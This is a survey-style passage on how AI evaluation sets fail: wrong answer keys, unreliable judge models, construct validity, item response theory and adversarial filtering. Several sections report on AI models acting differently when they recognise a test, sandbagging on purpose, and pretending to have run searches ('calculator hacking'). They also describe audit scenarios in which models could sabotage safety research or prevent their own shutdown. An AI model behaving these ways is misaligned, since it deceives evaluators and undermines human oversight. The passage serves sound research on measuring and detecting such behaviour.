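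Using models from several companies does not remove this problem, since their training data overlap. An auditor can reduce it by letting the models look up current sources or by comparing answer keys with their source documents. Agreement between models also can't help check a very hard problem if every model gives a different wrong answer. When a coding task's tests are too lax, all the models pass, so the auditor sees no disagreement.

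### Graders that cannot recognise a right answer

A grader can mark an answer wrongly even when the question and key are correct. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions. Omni-MATH's makers also trained a judge model, Omni-Judge, to compare answers with the key.

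The team first cleaned the questions. A mathematician read all of them twice, edited 647 (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for an automatic grader. Some of the tagged problems required a proof, but the key contained little more than "proven". Others relied on a missing picture, such as a problem about the perimeter of "the figure shown". GPT-5 responded to that problem with a request for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked the response wrong because the answer in the key was 23. GPT-5 pointed out missing information in 28 problems of this type. Omni-Judge marked 27 of those responses wrong, and GPT-5 mini, a second judge model, marked all 28 wrong.

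Competitions also set estimation problems, in which a close answer earns most of the points. In one case, GPT-5's estimate should have received 18.44 out of 20 points under the competition's rules, but the judge gave it zero.

Ballon and colleagues then removed all the tagged problems and had both judges grade five models on the remaining 4,181. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Fourteen came from faults in the problem or its answer key, and in the rest Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. Usually it had treated equal expressions as different, sometimes when one was just the other with a fraction simplified.

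With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place. The choice of judge mattered more as the problems got harder. For one of the five models, the two judges' scores differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest. Omni-Judge lowered some models' scores much more than others', perhaps because of how the models wrote their answers. A weak judge can distort a comparison more than a moderate number of wrong answer keys. Removing all 125 flagged medical questions raised every model's score by two to three points but changed the order only between two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

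A better judge does not make up for a wrong answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, which divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general rule that covers every such pair. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was instructed to trust the key. Omni-Judge marked it right, but its reasoning was flawed.

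The mathematicians found that error only because the two judges disagreed. Ballon and colleagues did not check the answer keys systematically, so some in the cleaned set are probably still wrong. They also tested only two judges, and they do not claim that GPT-5 mini is always right.

### Who finds the errors and who decides

Having experts write the questions did not prevent these faults. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified. But specialists found very few wrong answer keys among the finance problems that models generated from textbooks for FLAME. This suggests that the amount of checking matters more than who wrote the question. It does not show that models write better questions than professors, because textbook finance is much easier to get right than research mathematics.

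People still settled nearly all the disputes, a fact that supporters of expert-written suites can cite, and the reviewers on SWE-bench Pro were stricter than the agents. Models mostly reduced the time needed to search for errors. Yue and Vance's 12 models narrowed 5,406 questions to 69 that a person had to read, but the models missed some errors.

When a model also makes the final judgment about what counts as an error, it can report false ones, as happened outside evaluation in astrophysics. In November 2026, a widely shared post used Claude Opus 5.5 to report 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. The first on the list concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and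 did not consider it an error. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 were mistakes by the AI, which experts spotted quickly.

A few examples cannot give an error rate for the whole list. The task was also harder than checking MMLU. A single model had to judge whether a claim in a long technical paper was fair, whereas the MMLU check required 12 models to agree on one of four fixed options. Deciding whether an exam question is ambiguous takes similar judgment, and ambiguity was the most common fault in the medical questions on which leading models disagreed. *From Small to Large* publishes its 125 flags with both reviewers' reasons so that clinicians can make the final decision.

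## Does the set measure what its name says?

Even if clinicians corrected every answer key in a set of medical exam questions, a high score would show only that a model is good at medical exams. A hospital that wants to know whether the model gives patients sound advice would need other evidence.

### Five links

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation set as a task and a scoring method that stand in for an ability, such as reasoning. People use the score to make a claim about that ability. The items are only a sample of those the makers could have written. Construct validity therefore depends on each step from the ability to the task, the items, the score and finally the claim.

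Their worked example is GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic that GSM-Symbolic's makers turned into templates. Here is an invented item in the same style:

> A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?

GSM8K's makers presented the set as a test of informal reasoning ability. They noted that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so scores depend on both skills. A model that gives a wrong answer may have reasoned badly, or it may have overlooked a detail in the problem.

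The task also involves a third skill, arithmetic. A model can work out that the answer is 4 × 12 − 30 and then multiply wrongly. The makers gave their own model a calculator for this reason, but anyone who runs the set without one is testing arithmetic too. Bean and colleagues propose letting the model submit the expression and having the grader calculate it.

The items can be a poor sample even if the task is right. GSM8K's writers worked from varied prompts, but Bean and colleagues would add reworded versions of the same problem, because a model can solve one wording and fail another. They also cite the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its writers therefore choose convenient numbers, so success on it does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

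GSM8K's grader checks for an exact match. A strict grader could reject a correct answer written as "eighteen" instead of "18", much as coding tests reject working repairs that use an unexpected function name. The same grader would also give full marks to a model that had memorised the answer.

The last link is the claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but they want a clearer argument for treating that performance as evidence of logical reasoning in general. A company that cites a GSM8K score as proof that its model can reason about contracts would break the chain at this link, even if the other four were sound.

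### How 445 benchmarks hold up

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened out those that were clearly unsuitable, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. One expert coded each paper using a list of questions about its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

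| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 21.8% |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Items chosen purely for convenience | 12.3% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| No comparison with people | 67.6% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 68.8% |
| No evidence of construct validity | 46.6% |

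Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used a complete real-world task, such as writing a working database query to answer someone's question. Nearly every paper was weak in at least one area.

These shares are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid set. The review omits everything since 2024 and sets that companies release without peer review, so it is a better guide to academic habits than to the tests that laboratories rely on now.

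Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability precisely and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability. If the answer format is itself difficult, test the format separately or allow retries.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, for example by random sampling.
4. When reusing items from an older set or an exam, report its limitations and compare the scores on both.
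5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the claim.

The seventh takes little effort and can reveal a lot. For example, if most failures on problems like the baker's are multiplication slips, the set is measuring arithmetic.

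### Checking one set against others

Psychologists also check validity by comparing scores from different tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity).

Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* why this comparison is harder for language models. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on a mathematics set and a grammar set will rise together even if the two sets have little else in common. When researchers apply psychology's standard statistical methods to such scores, the "abilities" they extract largely measure model size. Kearns's model instead uses size to predict each ability and the abilities to predict the scores, allowing for measurement error. On public results for BIG-Bench Hard,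 this model fitted the data better than the psychologists' model, and its ability estimates predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than those of a rival method based only on size trends.

This weakens some of the evidence for generated tests. BenchMaker's close match with MMLU-Pro shows convergence, but scores on the same questions might correlate almost as well with scores on a set for an unrelated ability. The match is weak evidence until someone makes that second comparison.

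### One trait, two answers

Sometimes two sets with the same name give results that don't agree. In 2022 Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 traits that could make an AI dangerous, such as a desire for power or wealth and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs. People wrote about a third of them, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. One question asks whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review. The model answers with a single letter, and picking the option to start doing so today counts as power-seeking.

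In 2024 researchers used this set to test whether human-written and model-written questions gave different results. On average, GPT-3.5's rate of showing a trait differed by 14 percentage points between the two, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The differences were statistically significant for 14 of the 16 traits. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so whether a developer found the model fairly safe or alarming would have depended on which questions they used.

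Some of that gap may come from a simpler fault, because the researchers also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted in part of the data. If the 88% came from an inverted key, the true rate would be 12%, and the two sets would differ by 13 points instead of 63.

The researchers then had a stronger model write new questions from Anthropic's original definitions and examples. This cut the average gap to two or three points, but only after they had extracted the common topics of the human-written questions and told the model to write about them. For power-seeking, those topics included supervising others and becoming president of the United States. The measured rate of "power-seeking" therefore depends heavily on which situations the set's authors think of, since a model may decline the presidency and still approve its own code.

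Matching the human-written questions shows only that the two sets agree, and the human-written questions did not cover all the topics the researchers cared about. They also scored lower for quality. GPT-4o mini, as judge, gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written questions and 7.5 for examples by Anthropic's researchers. The rubric gave higher scores to questions that put the model in a realistic situation than to those that only asked about its preferences. A judge model may be biased toward the way other models write, so the difference of 0.9 is weak evidence that the model-written questions were better, but it is still a good reason not to treat the human-written ones as a gold standard.

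The model-written questions had stranger faults. Some answer options contained hints such as "(CORRECT)", some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. For the final version of the new set, the researchers left out the borrowed topics, asked for a wide range of settings and question styles, and discarded every question that the judge scored below 7. By their own measures, the new questions were only slightly more varied in topic than before.

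### Can the question draw out both answers?

The same group devised a check that needs no second set. They gave a model the definition of a trait, such as power-seeking, and told it to show that trait as much as possible in its answers, then told it to do the opposite. On a good set of questions, the share of power-seeking answers should be nearly 100% under the first instruction and nearly 0% under the second. Suppose a model normally scores 10%, but reaches only 30% when told to seek power. The 10% is then weak evidence that the model doesn't seek power, because these questions produce a low score even when it is told to.

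When a question failed this check, the researchers often found it confusing themselves or found that its answers were mislabeled. Other questions were so unethical that the model refused to answer them in any role. The new questions had a wider range for most traits but worked poorly for self-awareness. Many of the "unaware" answers described human experiences, such as loving spicy food, that the model would not claim to have.

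The check works only for tendencies, because a model cannot produce a fact it does not know, even on request. Even for tendencies, a weak model may not understand "power-seeking" well enough to act it out. The result also depends on how the instruction is worded. Better wording widened the range by up to 35 points for some traits.

Even a set that passes its checks measures a model's tendencies imperfectly, because a model's answer about what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Tools such as Petri and Bloom reduce this problem by putting the model in a situation and letting it act, but they create another problem.

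### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as a person may when an inspector is watching. It might also behave worse if it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

Models are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

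This kind of measurement has its own validity problems. All the judges rated real conversations as more lifelike when a Claude model had written the replies. The choice of replying model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. A question wording that worked well with one model could also be close to useless with another, so Li and colleagues choose the questions separately for each model.

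Standard tests are especially easy to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. It recognised private sets, whose questions are kept secret, as readily as public ones.

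### Does recognition change the score?

*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. When the experimenters added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell sharply in almost all the models they tried it on. This shows that awareness of a test can change a score, although an explicit note is a much stronger cue than a model's own suspicion.

Other work finds smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. A model can therefore be very good at recognising tests and still behave normally in them.

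A model's responses are also an unreliable guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found in each an internal signal that partly distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test. Either the models often notice tests without saying so, or the signal reflects something else, such as the style of the prompt.

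Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often referred to being tested.

### Scoring realism

One of the three main ways to measure how realistic a test is is to count how often the model mentions, without prompting, that it might be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models chances to sabotage safety research at an AI company. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Such counts give only a minimum for how often a model suspects a test, because they miss any suspicion it doesn't mention.

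Evaluators can also show a model the finished conversation and ask whether it was a test. However, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. It was also more suspicious of real conversations that were harmful or odd.

They prefer a direct comparison, in which a judge model sees one test and one real conversation and has to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong, so 50% would mean that it cannot tell them apart. Using real prompts, tools and code raised this rate for Petri's coding audits.

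The win rate can make a test look more realistic than it is. Other researchers found that as a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to accept an artificial conversation as real when that conversation came second in the pair. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was seven to nine points. When the same judges rated each conversation by itself, every artificial one scored below every real one. Evaluators can fix the order effect by showing each pair in both orders, but they should also report a second measure.

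### Making scenarios harder to spot

Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake output, and evaluators can remove them. Others come from the task itself. A model that suddenly has a chance to sabotage its own replacement has good reason to suspect a test, even if the files look convincing.

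To remove clues from the environment, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, inside Petri. They ran ordinary programming tasks there and asked the models to distinguish these sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. All the models still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real work. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate a test, because the model's behaviour is still representative if the same task would seem just as test-like in real use.

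Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. Adding real tools and code left the win rate near 0%. Making the scenario more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real tools and code to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

Anthropic took both approaches in Petri 2.0. A second model checks each message from the auditing model and sends unrealistic ones back for rewriting. Bloom can also filter out unrealistic scenarios. Anthropic's staff also rewrote Petri's scenarios, adding specific names and places and moving the opportunity to misbehave to a later, less obvious point. Together, the two changes to Petri cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%. As a side effect, some models missed the opportunity altogether, so they took fewer drastic actions without necessarily being safer.

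In later experiments with Petri, researchers had the tested model criticise each message for realism and choose the best of several revisions. This roughly tripled the win rate for three of the four models, though the rate stayed below 50%. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. Evaluators therefore can't correct the results of an unrealistic test by assuming that it understates every model's bad behaviour by the same amount.

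### Starting from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most of these difficulties by using real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They remove identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is a forecast of how common it will be after release, which OpenAI can later compare with the real rate.

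Models suspected a test about as often in these simulated conversations as in real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on three measures. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulations predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. A standard test made of prompts that had previously caused trouble covers only banned content, such as sexual material. For changes of that size in banned content, the standard test predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulations.

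The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of the 20 categories, though it did so in eight of the 11 categories where rates really had changed. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have run a search. This was 21 times more common than predicted, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real system closely enough.

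Conversations in which a model uses many tools are hard to replay, because the files and services it used have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it access to the original session and a copy of the code from that date. This raised the win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

Simulations still usually miss rare failures. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. An invented scenario can test the dangerous moment directly.

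### Definitions, variety and real use

The three approaches to making evaluation sets help with different steps in measuring an ability. Experts who write shared suites are best placed to define the ability, although Bean and colleagues' review suggests they often leave the definition vague. Their questions also tend to look like exam questions, which models recognise almost every time.

Generated sets can cover many more situations, which makes it less likely that one unusual situation will dominate the result. Petri 2.0, for example, has 181 scenarios. But a varied set is not necessarily representative. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios.

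Supporters of renewed or secret sets often draw on real material, which has realistic wording. A company's own logs also have the right mix of situations, but few people outside the company can use them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time.

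The researcher whose model gives in to doctors could use all three. A physician would decide which statements count as errors and how firmly the model should correct them. A language model would vary the specialty, the mistake and the doctor's tone. Real conversations would show how often the problem comes up and how doctors actually write. If one conversation in 5,000 includes a self-described doctor who makes a mistake, finding 300 real examples would require searching 1.5 million conversations, slightly more than Williams and colleagues analysed in their study of ChatGPT. At that rate, an outside evaluator would find about 200 examples, all at least two years old, in WildChat's roughly one million conversations.

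## Is the set hard for the right reasons?

Even if every doctor conversation is realistic, a low score can mean that the items are hard or that some of them are flawed. Exam boards have long used simple statistics to tell these apart. Evaluators can do the same for any set if they have kept every model's mark on every item.

### Reading a table of marks

In this invented table, six models have tried six items, and a 1 means that the model got the item right.

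| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share correct | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 0% | |
| Correlation with the rest | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.89 | none | |

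An item's share correct is p = k/M, where k of the M models got the item right. A lower p means a harder item. By this measure items 3 and 5 are equally hard, but the three best models got item 3 right and the three worst got item 5 right.

The item-total correlation brings out that difference. For items marked right or wrong, it is

r = ((M₁ − M₀)/s) × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ is the average score of the models that got the item right, M₀ is the average score of those that got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all the models' scores. The score should leave out the item in question. Otherwise, as *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a test for students, explains, the item is partly correlated with itself. Counting item 3 in the total would raise its correlation from 0.45 to 0.78.

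The models that passed item 5 averaged 1 on the other five items, and those that failed it averaged 3.7, so its correlation with the score on the other items is about −0.9. If its answer key is wrong and models A, B and C gave the true answer, correcting the key would also raise item 3's correlation to 0.89, because the faulty item distorted every model's total.

Item 6 has no correlation, since every model failed it.

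### A curve for each item

An item's share correct depends on who took the test, and an item that looks hard this year may look easy next year. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the models' abilities and the items' properties together. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model gets an item right is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

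Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A program searches for the values that best fit the whole table of marks. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually set the models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

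If an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model of ability 0 has a 12% chance of getting it right and a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the item separates the two models much less. With a discrimination of −2, the chances reverse to 88% and 12%, much like item 5.

Tests can be shorter when we know which items separate models well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted such curves to 5,255 items from eight safety sets, using results from 192 models. About ten items, chosen to suit the model under test, were enough to estimate its score on several of the sets. The same curves can help detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because it leaves an unusual pattern of marks. This method detected at least 80% of the cases in which researchers had told a model to sandbag selectively. *Expanding the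 AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST, 2026) used a related method on 22 models to estimate item difficulty and the uncertainty of the overall scores.

### Strong models fail, weak models pass

An average score summarises ability fully only if all the items measure the same thing. In that case a stronger model has a better chance on every item, so models that get one item right tend to get the others right too. Truong proves that scores on each item must then correlate positively with total scores. A clearly negative correlation suggests that the item is faulty or measures something else.

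To test the idea, experts read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine sets. In the worst set, 84% of those items had real faults. One item from GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, has a shopping bill that comes to seven dollars. The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models lost credit for copying the question's own notation. Another item, from a safety set, tests whether a model will write a stereotype by requesting a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

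A few such items can change a ranking. About 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, according to Truong, and the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second after researchers revised the set.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version of the curve with two more parameters:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The floor c allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling d is the highest chance of success any model can have, however able. Each item is fitted twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that the chance of success must rise with ability, and once with the ceiling at 0, so that it must fall. An item is flagged if the falling curve fits the models' marks better.

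Using 114 models and 19,164 items from seven sets, this method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had a wrong label. However, these figures come from GPT-5.4's judgments, which drew on several strong models' assessments. Because the method flags items where strong models disagree with the answer key, using a strong model to check them may overstate its precision. A much simpler rule, which counts how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%.

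*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compared many ways to flag faulty items, using sets where researchers had already identified them. This table gives the chance that each method ranks a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one, where 50% is guessing.

| Flag | High-school maths | GSM8K | MMLU (five subjects) |
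|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (b) | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Discrimination (a) | 71% | 87% | 84% |
| Correlation with the rest | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| Hardy and colleagues' measure | 91% | 87% | 86% |

Their own measure predicts the marks on one item from the marks on another, using the best-fitting curve that never falls, and averages the results over many pairs of items. Difficulty is the weakest of the four flags for faulty items on all three sets, so an auditor who reads only the hardest items will waste a lot of time. The comparison slightly favours the correlations, because Truong's audit used correlations to find some of the known faults.

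All these methods need many different models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used only six at a time, with 20 attempts per item, and flagged items that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, by more than chance would explain. It flagged 3.8% of GSM8K with six Qwen2.5 models and 28.1% with a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. On GPQA, the graduate-level science set, it flagged about half the items with every group of models, whereas Land and Bikel flagged only six of 165 items in GPQA Diamond. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* probably flagged so many GPQA items because small models mostly guess on such hard questions, so their order means little, and not because half the set is broken.

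Truong recommends using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. Evaluators can also check the whole table of results before trusting any flags. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) counts how often a stronger model does worse than a weaker one on the same item, and treats a rate above 30% as a warning that the curves will not fit the data.

A flag is only a reason to read the item, because a flagged question can be sound. Land and Bikel point out that weak models may guess at random while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Deleting such a question would hide a real weakness of the best models. A good correlation doesn't prove that an item is sound, either. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions with writing flaws were harder and also separated models better, perhaps because stronger models are better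 at working out what a badly worded question means.

### Keeping only the failures

Correlations can't help with items that every model fails, which are often the ones that makers of hard sets want. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, accepted only questions that several leading models had failed.

Suppose a team starts with 1,000 candidate items, 5% of which have wrong answer keys. A model gets 90% of the other items right, and the team keeps only the items on which the grader marks the model wrong. The team keeps 95 of the 950 items with correct keys. It also keeps all 50 items with wrong keys, because the model's correct answers don't match those keys. The finished set has 145 items, and 34% of them have wrong keys.

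A better model makes this worse:

| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 97% | 28.5 | 50 | 64% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

In general the faulty share is f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − s)), where f is the share of candidates with wrong keys and s is the model's accuracy on sound items. This holds only if the grader marks the model wrong on every item with a wrong key. In practice a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key and is marked right. If that happened on ten of the 50 items, the faulty share in the first row would be 30%.

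Expert review after the filter helps, but many faulty items can remain. If reviewers caught four out of five faulty items and rejected no sound ones, ten of the remaining 105 items would still be faulty, nearly twice the original rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that the makers of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and still estimated label noise of 14.7% in the rest.

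The same arithmetic applies to an old set as models improve, even if nobody filters it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that the share of bad questions in GSM8K and several other sets was larger than the error rate of leading models. Most of the "errors" these models still make on such a set may be correct answers.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, to physicists in the relevant subfields. The physicists found that the question or answer key was faulty in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model had made a real mistake in the other eight. Across six physics sets, they traced 19 of 308 apparent failures to the model.

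After the physicists removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the exam's physics section rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they had looked for faults only among questions that the model failed. A set on condensed-matter physics gives better evidence, because they dropped only one of its 50 questions and repaired 29, usually by stating a missing assumption. The score on that set rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

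Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 sound questions that the model still usually got wrong. In one, it found the three numbers it needed (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. In another, it missed a limiting case that the question explicitly allowed. Both are real errors, though the first has more to do with careful reading than with physics.

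### A handicap for the filter

Filtering out the items that a model answers correctly also puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models X and Y each answer 90% of the sound candidates correctly, and their errors are independent. If the team keeps the 95 sound items that X failed, X will probably fail most of them again, while Y will get about 86 right. The two models will get very different scores even though they are equally good. Real models tend to fail on many of the same items, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

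The researcher with the doctor conversations could get the comparison backwards this way. The old model gave way in 30 of 300 conversations and the new one in 45. If the researcher kept only the 30 in which the old model gave way, the new model would look better, although it gives way more often across all 300.

An evaluation set filtered with one model can be unfairly hard for that model and for any other built on the same pretrained base. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found, using an earlier generation of models, that stronger filters made the sets harder for every model, but that the models' ranking depended on which one had done the filtering.

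Recent sets often use a panel of models to filter questions, dropping any question that enough of them answer correctly. This spreads the scoring disadvantage across the panel and favors any model outside it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it circular to score models on items chosen using those models' own outputs. The simplest remedy is to leave the filtering models out of the ranking.

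### Can models write items that discriminate?

If language models could write sound items that separate other models well, makers would need to filter less. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *BenchBench*. They started with four human-written sets, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe). From each set they extracted a "domain card" listing its topics, typical terms and constraints. Six models then wrote new items from the cards, with quotas for topic, format, difficulty and the share of deliberately tricky questions. The task had nine versions, some in Chinese and some involving images.

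The designers wrote 16,669 items. Automatic checks and a judge model removed those that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or were impossible to score, which left 14,893. Ten models then answered the remaining items. For English computer science, both groups also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Designer | Items removed | Average item-total correlation | Items with a negative correlation | Average share correct |
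|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

Designers with more invalid items tended to write items that separated models less well, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many sets look hard because they are ambiguous or broken. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six designers and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. The surviving items were about equally hard whichever model wrote them.

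Models' skill at answering questions was only weakly correlated with their skill at writing them (rank correlation 0.37). At most eight models did both, so this figure is uncertain too, but it gives no reason to assume that the strongest available model will write the best test. Which model wrote the best questions also depended on the subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall but wrote the most discriminating items for computer science in Chinese.

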